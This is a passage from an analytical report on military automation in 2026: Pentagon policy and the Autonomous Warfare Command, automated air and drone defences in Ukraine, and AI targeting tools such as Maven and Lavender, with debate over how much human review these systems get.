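The year's largest plan was for a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September. A four-star officer would lead it, with powers like those of a separate armed service to buy and deploy drones and robots. A temporary team, Project Agincourt, is preparing the command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the team's memo of 30 November, which calls for a nominee for commander by 7 January and initial operations by 1 October 2027. The command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress does not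 act.

### The reasons officials gave

| Document | Main reasons | Is an opponent's AI among them? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Fast or numerous attacks, as grounds for exemption from review | No |
| AI strategy, January | A race for military AI; commercial progress; a more lethal and efficient force | Yes, without naming a country |
| NSPM-11, June | Rivals' AI; past bureaucracy; dependence on single suppliers | Yes, without naming a country |
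| Counter-drone memos, September and November | Small drones; slow approvals | None reported |
| Autonomous Warfare Command, September to November | Drone warfare; AI-enabled targeting; slow purchasing; cost | Possibly |

Trump's memorandum contains the plainest statement of pressure to automate. In it, he accuses competitors of fielding AI and autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight" and says earlier administrations meanwhile held American forces back. But the public text identifies no rival system that American defences could not answer in time, and it mentions "time-sensitive" missions without arguing that human approval is too slow for them. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) gives "surging demand" as a reason for faster adoption.

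Hegseth's January strategy describes military AI as a race and calls for better simulations to "stay ahead of AI-enabled adversaries". It says the United States leads that race and attributes the race's pace to American companies. A country that automates to extend its lead is competing, but not reacting to an enemy that has already automated. The strategy also includes domestic incentives. Future funding will depend partly on how much people use AI systems, and exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose money. A commander who wants to protect an exercise's budget therefore has a reason to include AI even if the imaginary enemy has none.

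Vincent reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) that Hegseth cited advances in drone warfare and AI-enabled targeting as reasons for the new command. It is unclear from this whether he meant an enemy's targeting, since American forces also use AI for targeting. He also drew a lesson from Ukraine about adapting quickly. Oliverio reported in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) that the command's purpose is to fix a purchasing system that lags behind technology. The command's official mission statement includes "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than one's own side on each exchange of weapons. This goal would matter just as much against drones flown by hand.

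Members of Congress have cited adversaries to argue for both speed and caution. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, made the pressure claim when he told NOTUS that policy must take account of "what the adversaries are doing", because American forces will have to respond to new capabilities. But Gallego's letter cites a clever enemy as a reason for more testing. Horowitz, interviewed for NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, was less worried about the rewrite than Gallego because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. He still thought Congress could usefully write the human role into law.

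Officials may also choose reasons that help them get funding. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon body that buys and develops autonomous systems, started in late 2025 with $225 million. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the budget request for fiscal year 2027 was roughly $54 billion, about 240 times as much. Anyone defending such an increase before Congress has good reason to emphasise what rivals are doing. The threat may be real, but a public speech is weak evidence that it drove the decision to automate. Internal plans from before the budget debate would be better evidence.

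### Russia, Ukraine and the UN talks

If rivals push each other to automate, there should be evidence of that pressure on both sides. American statements about competitors are poor evidence of what those competitors think, and neither Trump's memorandum nor the January strategy cites a Chinese or Russian plan.

The war in Ukraine offers a more direct case, though the evidence is second-hand. CSIS reports that Russian military theorists have repeatedly named Delta, Ukraine's battle-management software, as a clear Ukrainian advantage, and that Moscow has urgently begun building its own version, called Svod. That looks like one side adopting software because the other has it. Delta combines reports from drones, satellites and other sources on a shared map, helps drone crews avoid each other, and uses AI to analyse video. Copying it would not by itself move the decision to fire from a person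 to a machine. The example can also come from a partner, as when US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll praised Delta to senators as a model of what American forces lack.

Militaries in that war also have reasons to automate that have little to do with the enemy's AI. A typical strike by a single small drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer and a commander, and CSIS concludes that only software can reduce that burden. In October 2025 Russia attacked Ukrainian cities with about 5,300 Shahed-type drones and 222 missiles. Defenders facing such numbers would want automation even if every drone followed a fixed course. Jamming also gives attackers a reason to let the drone make more of the decisions.

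Russia may already have done so with the V2U, an attack drone that Ukrainian intelligence described as autonomous in 2025. Just Security reports that it can perceive, select and engage targets without an operator. In *Defining Autonomy*, CSIS says in one passage that nobody has fielded full autonomy on board a drone and that Russia has come closest, but in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. If analysts who follow the war closely cannot settle what the V2U can do, a rival government may well base its response on what it fears the drone can do.

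An international agreement could relieve some of this pressure. Governments began discussing autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons more than a decade ago, and since 2016 a group of government experts has had a mandate to meet every year. The UN's New Agenda for Peace set a 2026 target for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons. Just Security reported in July that the core goals remained unmet, partly because governments disagree on how to define an autonomous weapon. In March the Congressional Research Service (2026) noted that a growing number of states and campaign groups wanted regulation or a ban.

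The definition of an autonomous weapon can determine whether a treaty bans a defensive system. A ban on weapons that no person supervises would allow a ship's gun that operates under human supervision, but a ban based on the US directive's broader definition would make the same gun illegal unless negotiators wrote in an exemption.

### Slow adoption, and practice that departs from policy

Despite talk of a race, American officials complain that their own side is slow. Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, has said the department has historically made too little use of AI. Officials who want faster purchasing have an interest in making this complaint, but the counter-drone memos identify specific obstacles, such as software authorisations that take months.

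CSIS attributes the problem to how the services organise their work. The Pentagon has been trying for years to connect all its sensors and weapons in a single network. In March 2026 it made Maven, a targeting system, the core of that effort, but the Navy, Air Force and Army each kept building their own connecting software. Drone makers supply control programs that work only with their own products. In May the Army held what was essentially a hackathon at Fort Carson to get different companies' systems to exchange data. Army units told CSIS they were still struggling with mismatched versions of the software that soldiers use for maps and messages.

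This evidence suggests that pressure is not enough to bring about adoption. The obstacles are mostly radio frequencies, contracts, incompatible software and safety reviews, and a more capable enemy does not remove them. The pressure claim could still be true, since a government can feel threatened and yet buy slowly.

Safety reviews differ from the other obstacles because the delay may be needed to find a fault. A design is much harder to change once thousands of copies are in service, which is a reason to certify it before purchase. But drone tactics and software change within months, so a design may be out of date by the time it passes. The directive's first review and the Senate draft reflect the first concern, and Hegseth's January strategy reflects the second. *Defining Autonomy* proposes trying out autonomous systems in training exercises now and systematically evaluating how they fail,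 which would produce evidence earlier but would not settle which designs are acceptable.

In October 2026 a congressional watchdog reported that Pentagon AI projects do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026). The projects the watchdog surveyed included weapons that recognise targets.

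Operators can also keep more control than the technology requires. The American company Anduril makes a drone called the Altius that can carry out an entire mission by itself, and markets it as having an operator "on the loop". Yet Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said that the operator still makes the final decision on whether to attack. If his account is accurate, someone who knew only the drone's capabilities would wrongly assume that the machine makes this decision.

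## What is known of automated air and drone defences in service

Policy documents set out what militaries may automate, but researchers have to look at the weapons to find out what militaries have automated. Bode and Watts compiled a catalogue of 28 air defence systems for their 2021 report. At least 60 states have operated one or more of them. The richest source on newer defences against drones is Ukraine, where officials regularly publish interception rates.

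### The catalogue of 28 systems

Bode and Watts chose 28 systems of three types, from the main developers of autonomous weapons and from every period since the 1970s. Twelve are American or Russian, and only two are Chinese. Bode and Watts deliberately included Phalanx and Iron Dome, which campaigners against autonomous weapons had described as unproblematic. They also included Aegis and two Russian systems, Buk and Tor, because each had shot down an airliner. They left out the launchers that protect tanks. They dropped a Russian missile defence, the A-135, because they found almost nothing public about its automation.

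This is a reasonable way to pick instructive cases, but the sample is not representative, so the catalogue cannot be used to estimate what share of the world's air defences have an automatic mode or how often such systems make mistakes.

Each entry lists the system's maker, users, history, range, targets and upgrades, and describes which functions are automatic without scoring them. An earlier dataset by Heather Roff instead coded 284 weapons for 18 separate capabilities. Where they could, Bode and Watts also recorded the time from detection to engagement in automatic mode and how many targets the system can track and engage at once. These two numbers are rough indicators of how much room a person has to intervene.

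| Type | Number | Examples | Reported automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close-in weapons, the last defence of a ship or base | 11 | Phalanx, Goalkeeper, Pantsir-S1 | Can track and target automatically; several respond in about 6 seconds |
| Area defences, which cover a wider region | 11 | Patriot, Iron Dome, S-400 | Patriot can leave only the launch decision to a person, or fire automatically; the S-400 responds in 9 to 10 seconds |
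| Defences against ballistic missiles | 6 | Aegis, Arrow, THAAD | Aegis and Arrow have automatic modes; India's system may need a person only to abort |

Machines in all three groups can detect, track and rank targets, and in automatic mode the operator can only veto an attack before the weapon fires. Five of the close-in weapons reportedly respond in about six seconds. An operator who needed 15 seconds to examine a track, as in the earlier drone raid example, would not finish before the gun fired. The Russian S-400 can reportedly engage 36 targets at once, which would be too many for one person to consider individually even with more time.

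Bode and Watts conclude that operators have moved from active control to passive supervision over several decades. The change came through small upgrades, such as faster radar and new software, each of which left the crew with a little less to do and less time to do it in. In their view, the operator's remaining job is both minimal and impossibly complex, because a person who has done little for hours must judge in seconds whether the machine is right.

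Bode and Watts also argue that states have bought and used these weapons for so long that they now tacitly accept a small role for the operator as normal, although they never debated whether it was appropriate. They worry that this unspoken standard will undermine the UN talks on autonomous weapons, where governments have mostly discussed future technology. From 2020 to 2025, Bode led AUTONORMS, a project funded by the European Research Council that examined how military practice creates such standards.

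Some upgrades give the operator more information. The French company Thales added an infrared camera to its Crotale missile system, and says the operator can now see whether a dot on the radar is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone. A crew with that camera may have better control than earlier crews did, even though the rest of the system has become more automatic.

### From capability to use

The catalogue draws on manufacturers' brochures, defence ministries' fact sheets, research institutes and the press. These sources are good evidence that a system has an automatic mode, but they are less reliable on how well it works, since manufacturers have little reason to publicise failed tests. The word "autonomous" can also mislead, because in some brochures it means only that a battery can fight without a connection to other batteries. Bode and Watts call their entries indicative.

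Even less is known about how these systems are used in combat, because commanders decide whether to switch on an automatic mode under rules of engagement that are usually secret and change with the situation. In 2014 Lord Astor, answering a parliamentary question for the Ministry of Defence, wrote that a person authorised every release of a weapon in British operations, including by Phalanx. If he was right, British crews authorised each firing of Phalanx even though the gun can find and fire at targets without them.

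A system with a fast stated response time may still perform poorly in combat. Pantsir-S1, one of the systems credited with a six-second response, reportedly struggled against small drones in Libya, and drones destroyed some of its launchers.

The catalogue therefore supports the adoption claim much better than the transfer claim. Makers had produced more than 850 Phalanx guns for over 20 states by 2017, and one estimate puts the number of close-in weapons of all kinds at about 2,000. Navies therefore own weapons that can choose targets and fire, but only combat logs could show how often the weapons have done so and how often an operator stopped them. Bode and Watts fill part of this gap with detailed studies of shootdowns that went wrong, but such accidents are unusual engagements.

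The argument about norms is plausible but harder to test. Wide sales do not prove general acceptance, because a navy that lets a gun fire automatically at missiles over open sea may still object to the same arrangement near an airport. Directive 3000.09 is better evidence for it. The directive exempts supervised local defences from senior review, which suggests that the Pentagon regards them as established and acceptable. But the Pentagon published that rule, so the acceptance is explicit in this case at least.

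### Faster drones over Ukraine

Ukraine has had to rebuild its drone defences twice in a year. At first the main problem was the number of Shahed-type drones, slow propeller-driven aircraft that Russia launches at cities in large groups. Ukraine responded with interceptor drones, cheap aircraft that chase and hit the attackers. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that interceptor sorties rose by nearly 55 per cent from February to March, and that by May interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 drones of various types. Ukraine stopped 80.2 per cent of Russian air attacks in December 2025 and 90 per cent in March, according to *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* (Kossov, 2026).

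Russia then fitted its drones with jet engines. It launched about 350 of the new models in June and 1,500 in July. The extra speed gave Ukraine's mobile fire groups, small teams that shoot at drones from the ground, less time to react. Their time fell from about a minute to as little as six seconds in some cases, according to Katola (2026), in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production*. Six seconds is roughly the response time of the automatic guns in Bode and Watts's catalogue.

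Ukraine's interception rate against Russian jet drones fell sharply and then recovered. President Zelensky said that Ukraine stopped about 55 per cent of the 2,730 launched in September, so some 1,200 got through (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). *From laser to F-16 cannon* (Katola, 2026) reports that about a third got through in October. By the last week of November the interception rate was 77 per cent, and on 6 December Mykhailo Drapatyi, the commander-in-chief, put it at 80 per cent or more.

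Officials count interceptions differently. Drapatyi said that Ukraine stops 95 to 100 per cent of ordinary Shaheds, depending on the weather. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) reports a General Staff figure of 91 per cent for all drones without jet engines. On one count, about 255 jet drones and 70 others got through that week, so jet drones made up nearly four-fifths of those that escaped.

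The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reports 408,000 hits between January and late October, or nearly 1,400 a day, in *Ukraine’s Defence Forces have neutralized over 400,000 russian drones* (2026). Soldiers record each hit on video in Delta, the battle-management system described earlier, and a separate government body verifies it. This check matters because units earn reward points for shooting down jet drones and might otherwise exaggerate. But the videos cannot confirm how many drones Russia launched, which is also needed to calculate an interception rate. The ministry breaks down its total by type of target but not by the weapon used or by whether a person approved the shot, so the world's largest set of verified interceptions provides no evidence about transfer.

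### Robot guns, interceptor crews and fighter pilots

The most automated Ukrainian defence that has reached service is Sky Sentinel, a turret with a heavy machine gun, cameras and other commercial sensors. In *Sky Sentinel*, a US Army paper, Serowik (2026) says its software can detect, track and engage drones autonomously. That would make it a cheap land-based system similar to Phalanx, at $150,000 a turret. Serowik adds that its range is short and bad weather can impair it.

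Sky Sentinel is well past the prototype stage. UNITED24 (2026), the Ukrainian government's fundraising platform, announced in October that more than 12 turrets were protecting Kyiv, that another eight would follow, and that turrets had already shot down jet drones, including the Geran-5. UNITED24 was raising money for air defence at the time, so this is an interested party's claim, and it gave no hit rate. Igor Romanenko, a retired Ukrainian general, told 24 Канал (*Суттєво посилили ППО*, 2026) that few details were available, though he too said the turrets had shot down jet drones.

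It remains unclear how many people each turret needs, and whether a soldier in Kyiv approves each burst, watches and can stop the firing, or only switches the turret on. These facts would show whether the turret automates the decision to fire or only the aiming. Other Ukrainian guns are less automated. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Puts AI-Guided Machine-Gun Turret on Helicopter to Hunt Russian Shaheds* describes a remotely controlled machine gun that uses AI to track targets and improve accuracy.

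Interceptor drones are far more numerous than turrets, and most still depend on crews. AI has begun to steer some interceptors into their fast-moving targets during the last part of the flight. On 8 December Ukraine announced that an AI-guided interceptor had hit a Geran-5 head-on, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine war latest* (2026). A head-on approach leaves very little time for steering corrections because the two aircraft's speeds add together. One announced success shows that the technique can work in combat, but not how often it fails. A crew using this kind of guidance can still make the decision to attack, choosing the target and launching the interceptor while software flies only the final seconds.

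Results vary widely among Ukraine's interceptor drone crews. Pavlo Yelizarov, deputy commander of Ukraine's air force, said that of more than 300 crews examined, 170 had not shot down a single Shahed in a year, while 66 had shot down more than ten each. In one region, 24 of 28 crews had shot down nothing. Delo.ua's *Понад половина перевірених екіпажів дронів-перехоплювачів не збили жодної цілі у 2026 році* reports these figures and the air force's explanation that many crews are new and that experienced ones do much better. Some crews may also have had few drones to shoot at. If experience explains much of the gap, interception still depends heavily on human skill. The gap also gives Ukraine a reason to automate that is unrelated to Russian AI, because reliable software could spare each new crew months of learning.

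Drapatyi said that F-16s, which are flown by pilots on board, account for 40 per cent of all the jet drones Ukraine shoots down. At an overall interception rate of 80 per cent, F-16s would be stopping about 32 of every 100 jet drones launched, and all other defences combined about 48. Peck (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s F-16s are being worn out from intercepting Russian drones* that by July F-16s had destroyed more than 2,500 attack drones of all kinds, and that the work was wearing out a small fleet. Air-to-air missiles are also in short supply.

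Drapatyi's plans do not suggest that machines will soon replace these people. Militarnyi's *From FPV Drones to Ballistic Missiles* (2026) quotes him as saying that Ukraine is adding crews and waiting for a cheap, mass-produced weapon against jets. Six Ukrainian manufacturers are working on one, and two have systems that are starting to show results. He hopes for a simple surface-to-air missile, which would help whether a person or a computer ordered the launch. Ukraine has also shot at drones with a laser, but a presidential adviser said it was too early to discuss mass production.

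In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington, judged that the AI drone revolution had not yet arrived. Eighteen months later, robot guns guard a capital and software steers some interceptors to their targets, so that judgement needs some revision, but its main point still holds. *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare* (Hunder, 2026) reported that drones on both sides were "still mostly flown by pilots" in June 2026, and the December figures show a defence that relies on human crews and fighter pilots.

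The official Hunder interviewed, Danylo Tsvok, heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre. He wants a single system that recommends decisions at every level, from front-line units to the high command, and expects a "war of operating systems" with Russia within three to five years. This would greatly expand the use of decision support, but it is a forecast by the official responsible for carrying it out. Commanders would still make the decisions under his plan, though it is uncertain whether they would scrutinise the system's recommendations or simply approve them.

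### How much of the pressure comes from Russian AI

The war is a good test of the pressure claim because Russia changed its methods while Ukraine was adapting to them. The most damaging change in 2026 was the use of faster, jet-powered drones. They shortened the decision window as the earlier formula predicts, and would have done so even if they had all flown fixed courses with no AI aboard.

Russian operators steer some of the drones that Ukraine most wants to stop. In November, Kyiv deployed a large jamming system against Shaheds steered by radio, according to *Anti-MESH Dome Deployed in Kyiv to Disrupt Shahed Communications* (Safronov, 2026). If the jamming works well, Russia will have a stronger incentive to let these drones guide themselves.

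Russia has used AI too, but later and mostly nearer the front. Ukrainian forces first intercepted Molniya attack drones equipped with AI in late June 2026. So far, speed and numbers explain Ukraine's automation better than Russian AI does. Their effects could become harder to separate if Russia uses AI to coordinate large groups of jets.

Ukraine's defences also depend on communications links. Restrictions on American satellite services in October showed how much Ukraine relies on US technology, according to Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026). An interceptor that its crew steers over a network may become useless if the network slows down. A turret with its own sensors and software can keep firing, so unreliable communications are another reason to automate.

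### Russia, and trials by NATO and the United States

Much less is known about Russian defences against Ukrainian drones. The catalogue lists several Russian weapons with fast automatic modes, including Pantsir, but Russia has also turned to interceptor drones. It first used the Upyr-PVO interceptor in combat in November 2026, against a large Ukrainian raid, according to Militarnyi's *Russians Begin Using Upyr-PVO Drones to Intercept Ukrainian Long-Range UAVs* (2026). The drone's degree of automation and its results are unclear. There is therefore evidence from only one side for the claim that the two sides are pushing each other to hand decisions to machines.

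NATO held its largest recent trials in Latvia in October 2026. *Destroying 9 million drones a year* (Cazalet, 2026) describes two weeks of experiments at two training areas, with three linked parts. One tested networks that connect sensors, commanders and weapons. Another used software to build a shared picture of targets and give commanders options. The third combined radars, command software and weapons to stop drones. Companies tested and improved their products during the trials. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's work on future capabilities, said the purpose was to find problems that needed solving.

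The trials are therefore evidence of what NATO wants to automate. Its "options" for commanders are decision support, with the choice left to a person. One observation from the range also shows why it is hard to assess the result of an engagement, which is the last step. After an interceptor hit a target built to resemble a Shahed, the target descended in a long glide. A system that treated every hit as a kill might move on too soon, while one that kept firing until the drone fell would waste ammunition. Results against a few targets on a range cannot predict how a system would perform on a night with hundreds of drones, jamming and bad weather.

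American forces have had automatic modes on Phalanx, Patriot and Aegis for decades, but they are still working out how to defend bases from small drones. In April 2026 Serowik recommended that the US Army adopt cheap automated guns like Ukraine's, which suggests that the Army did not have enough of them. Such guns would not have removed the delay in the American base-defence exercises mentioned earlier, where a controller was waiting for imagery.

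### Does human approval make fast defence worse?

A smaller human role can be an advantage when time is short. If a gun has six seconds to stop a missile and an officer needs ten to approve the shot, the missile will hit the ship before the gun can fire. Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, argues that some systems, such as ship self-defence, work better without a person approving each target. She says it is very hard to justify keeping a person there for safety's sake in those cases.

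Davidovic, a philosopher at the University of Iowa, also doubts that approval means much even when there is time for it. Militaries test a weapon together with its operators. If the operators keep rejecting correct recommendations, the developers change the display or the training until the operators accept them. Suppose that testers distrust the software whenever a target stands beside something that looks like a school bus but is not. The developers might remove that object from the screen. The testers would then agree with the software more often and be right more often, but it would also be easier for operators to approve targets. A person who approves targets on such a screen is partly carrying out a judgement that the developers made months before.

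Davidovic's third argument is moral. An officer can use a description, such as an armed person in enemy uniform approaching a base, to select one attacker, or can give it to a machine and let it find everyone who fits. She sees no significant moral difference between the two if the information is equally good, and would judge them by which makes fewer mistakes. She accepts that there should be a human approver where one makes the system safer, and that some uses of AI may be unacceptable altogether.

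Bode and Watts also think that human control over fast defences is often an illusion and that more training would not be enough to fix it, but they draw the opposite conclusion. For them, control at the moment of use requires an operator who understands how the system picks targets and where it tends to fail, knows what is happening around it, can question its choice before it fires, and can abort. They want international law to treat these conditions as firm limits on new weapons. In their view, a weapon too fast for anyone to meet them exceeds those limits, and removing the operator would only formalise the lack of human control.

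Bode and Watts also question where the need for speed comes from. Vice Admiral Jon Hill, then director of the US Missile Defense Agency, said in 2019 that modern reaction times left "no other answer" than to use AI. They call this something of a self-fulfilling prophecy, since the demand for faster reactions drives the automation that people can't keep up with. That criticism is fair when a military speeds up its own systems because it can, but weaker when the enemy sets the pace. Ukraine's fire groups lost most of their minute because of a Russian engine, and slower Ukrainian software would not have restored that time.

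The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, takes a position between the two. In 2020 it judged that Phalanx and Iron Dome seemed to stay within meaningful human control because they work within tight limits, target munitions and let a person override them. Bode and Watts object that the override may exist only in theory, and that a weapon meant to target munitions can still hit an aircraft carrying people if it misidentifies a track.

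Part of this dispute is about facts. In an invented example, a system tracks 998 attacking drones and two friendly aircraft that its software has wrongly labelled hostile. Without a human approver, the system fires on both aircraft. With an approver, one of the two mistakes is caught, but the delay lets 20 more drones through. Real numbers would depend on how often the software is wrong, how often a hurried operator notices, and how much harm the delay does. Neither Davidovic nor Bode and Watts report a trial that measured these. Such a trial would compare the same raids with and without an approver, and would include friendly aircraft among the targets. This is a practical concern in Ukraine, where F-16s chase the same drones that the turrets shoot at.

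The other part is about values, and no trial could settle it. Two people who accepted every number in the example could still disagree about whether one aircraft is worth 20 drones, or whether a person should have to consider each use of force even when more people die overall as a result. Davidovic would go by the results. Bode and Watts would keep the requirement for human judgement as a legal limit, and accept that this would rule out some weapons. Drones that get through kill people in Ukraine, where the UN counted 95 per cent more civilian deaths in October 2026 than in October 2025. A Ukrainian commander with that figure in mind may have few qualms about a gun that fires by itself at a Geran-5, but might feel differently about a missile battery beside an open civilian airport, where the defender's mistake could kill more people than the attack.

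## What is known of software that detects targets and cyberattacks

Software can take over part of a decision to strike without firing a weapon. Before an officer can approve or refuse a strike, a person or a program has to present a target. Where software does this, it determines which objects the officer sees, in what order, and with what confidence score.

Suppose a model searches a day's drone video of an area where an enemy has hidden 100 rocket launchers. It gives each object a score between 0 and 1 for how closely it resembles a launcher. If the screen shows only objects that score above 0.9, analysts see 70 objects, 60 of which are launchers. If it shows everything above 0.5, they see 500 objects, 90 of which are launchers. Lowering the threshold therefore reveals 30 more launchers but adds 400 false alarms. Whoever sets the threshold makes this tradeoff before the analysts start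 work. The analysts can then reject false alarms, but they can't identify launchers that the screen doesn't show.

Annett and Giordano warn of a feedback loop in which commanders assess a strike using the same data system that proposed it. If the system misidentified a farm truck as a launcher, it may then report that the strike destroyed a launcher.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a case from the 2019 American raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Software from Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for using AI in targeting, detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a survivor, said that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. He lost an arm, and both friends died. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.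 A person ordered the attack, but might not have faced that decision if the software had not detected the vehicle.

### How Maven turns sensor data into a recommended target

The Maven Smart System grew out of that programme and is now the Pentagon's main targeting software. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains how it works, drawing on public demonstrations, interviews and documents from Palantir, which builds the system.

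The system collects data from many sources, such as drone video, radar and intercepted communications. In 2024 it drew on 179 sources at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. Computer-vision models search the images and put a yellow box around each potential target, and analysts can confirm or reject the label. The object then appears on a map that also shows friendly forces and civilian populations. When a user selects it, the software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it by factors such as time, distance and fuel. Once the chain of command approves, the user can send the order and watch the result through the same system.

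Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes how intelligence staff prepare for a planned campaign by building a database of thousands of possible targets and a list of places that forces must not strike. Specialists match targets to munitions, a lawyer advises the commander, and planners turn the database into a war plan. Maven speeds up several of these steps.

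Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said during the Iran campaign that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when, DefenseScoop reported. His spokesman said that AI did the initial screening of incoming data while analysts concentrated on higher-level analysis and verification, according to a Bloomberg article that also appeared in Jewish World Review as *War games*. If both statements are true, people may decide on every target that American forces strike without examining the data that software screened out.

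Software that speeds up analysts' work need not reduce the thought they give each target. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, said that analysts once spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If software did all the gathering, an analyst could handle more than 30 times as many targets and still spend as long analysing each one. Cukor's figures are presumably rough, and he has an interest in Maven's reputation, but the argument is reasonable, though it depends on commanders leaving analysts that time.

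*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that in evaluations by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent. These figures date from 2024 and were still the latest public ones in August 2026. They are for software and people working separately, but in practice people check the software's labels. Together, people and software might do better than either alone, or the analysts might do worse than 84 per cent because they defer to the software.

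Some evidence suggests that users notice errors. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that soldiers saw one of Maven's algorithms perform worse as the weather changed, and worked with its developers to improve it.

### Twenty people compared with two thousand

The best-known measure of what Maven can do also comes from Probasco. She reports that the 18th Airborne Corps' targeting cell, with about 20 people, matched the performance of a celebrated cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000.

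The comparison comes from the corps's Scarlet Dragon exercises, which progress from simulations to live fire at practice targets. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one exercise. Probasco deliberately left out operational details, so it is hard to tell whether "performance" means speed, number of targets or accuracy.

The groups of 20 and 2,000 people may not be comparable either. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe the 2,000 as support staff whom the Iraq cell needed to function. The figure of 20 excludes the engineers at at least 21 companies who helped develop Maven.

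Even if the comparison is fair, a hundredfold cut in staff is evidence that the software saved labour, but not necessarily that it took over human judgement. That depends on what the other 1,980 people were doing. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that staff used eight or nine separate systems and were "literally moving detections left and right" between them. Automating that copying would transfer little judgement to the software, much less than automating the choice of which detections to pass on.

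Army leaders want to raise the pace to 1,000 decisions an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. A single commander who considered all of them would have 3.6 seconds for each. C4ISRNET reported in 2024 that a "target pass" in the exercises took less than a minute, but the time for one pass does not show that a cell can sustain 1,000 decisions an hour.

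### A thousand targets in a day

American forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Maven, with Anthropic's language model Claude, to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets, but they may overstate the software's role. According to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, the Washington Post reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Defense One describes Claude as an interface that helps Maven's other parts work together, and says that Claude does not directly recommend targets.

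It is also unclear how much faster this was than in earlier wars. CSIS calls it a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that Cooper described the attack as nearly double the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. If he was comparing numbers of targets, American forces managed about 500 in a day without Maven, and the increase was nearly twofold.

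The pace fell after the first day. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports Stanley's statement that Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. The number of Maven users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September. Kane and Chaudhry write that Project Maven now cites a rate of 5,000 targets a day.

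The average time available for each target is the number of reviewers on duty times the length of the period, divided by the number of targets. How many people reviewed targets for the Iran campaign is not public, so the staffing levels below are invented.

| Reviewers on duty at any time | 1,000 targets a day | 5,000 targets a day | 1,000 decisions an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 17 seconds | 3.6 seconds |
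| 5 | 7 minutes | 86 seconds | 18 seconds |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 6 minutes | 72 seconds |
| 100 | 2 hours 24 minutes | 29 minutes | 6 minutes |

A thousand targets in a day is compatible with both careful review and rubber-stamping. If 20 reviewers are on duty around the clock and one of them examines each target, they have about 29 minutes per target. If three of them have to examine every target separately, each has less than ten minutes. If they also reject half of the candidates, they have to examine 2,000 to approve 1,000, and each reviewer has less than five minutes per candidate. But staff may have checked many of the first day's targets long before the war, in which case the day's rate is a poor guide to how carefully anyone reviewed them.

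More time helps only if reviewers have good information. An American missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people. Defense One reports that the building once belonged to a neighbouring military base but was fenced off from it between 2013 and 2016, and that the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. Defense One infers that targeting had become too fast for people to check. Kane and Chaudhry say the evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases rather than a discrete AI error. Investigators would need evidence that reviewers skipped a check they would otherwise have made to show that speed was to blame.

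### How long Israeli officers spent on Lavender's suggestions

The most detailed public dispute about review times concerns Lavender, software that the Israeli military used in Gaza. In April 2024 the news site +972 reported that the army had used it to mark tens of thousands of people as suspected militants. Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) quotes one of its sources, who said he spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, only to make sure the target was male. Officers put the error rate at about 10 per cent. Kane and Chaudhry report that 37,000 people were flagged. If that error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of them were not militants.

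The Israeli military denies this account. It told the Guardian that the system was only a database for cross-referencing intelligence and contained no list of confirmed operatives whom forces could attack. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently, but +972's source was describing what he did in practice rather than what the rules required.

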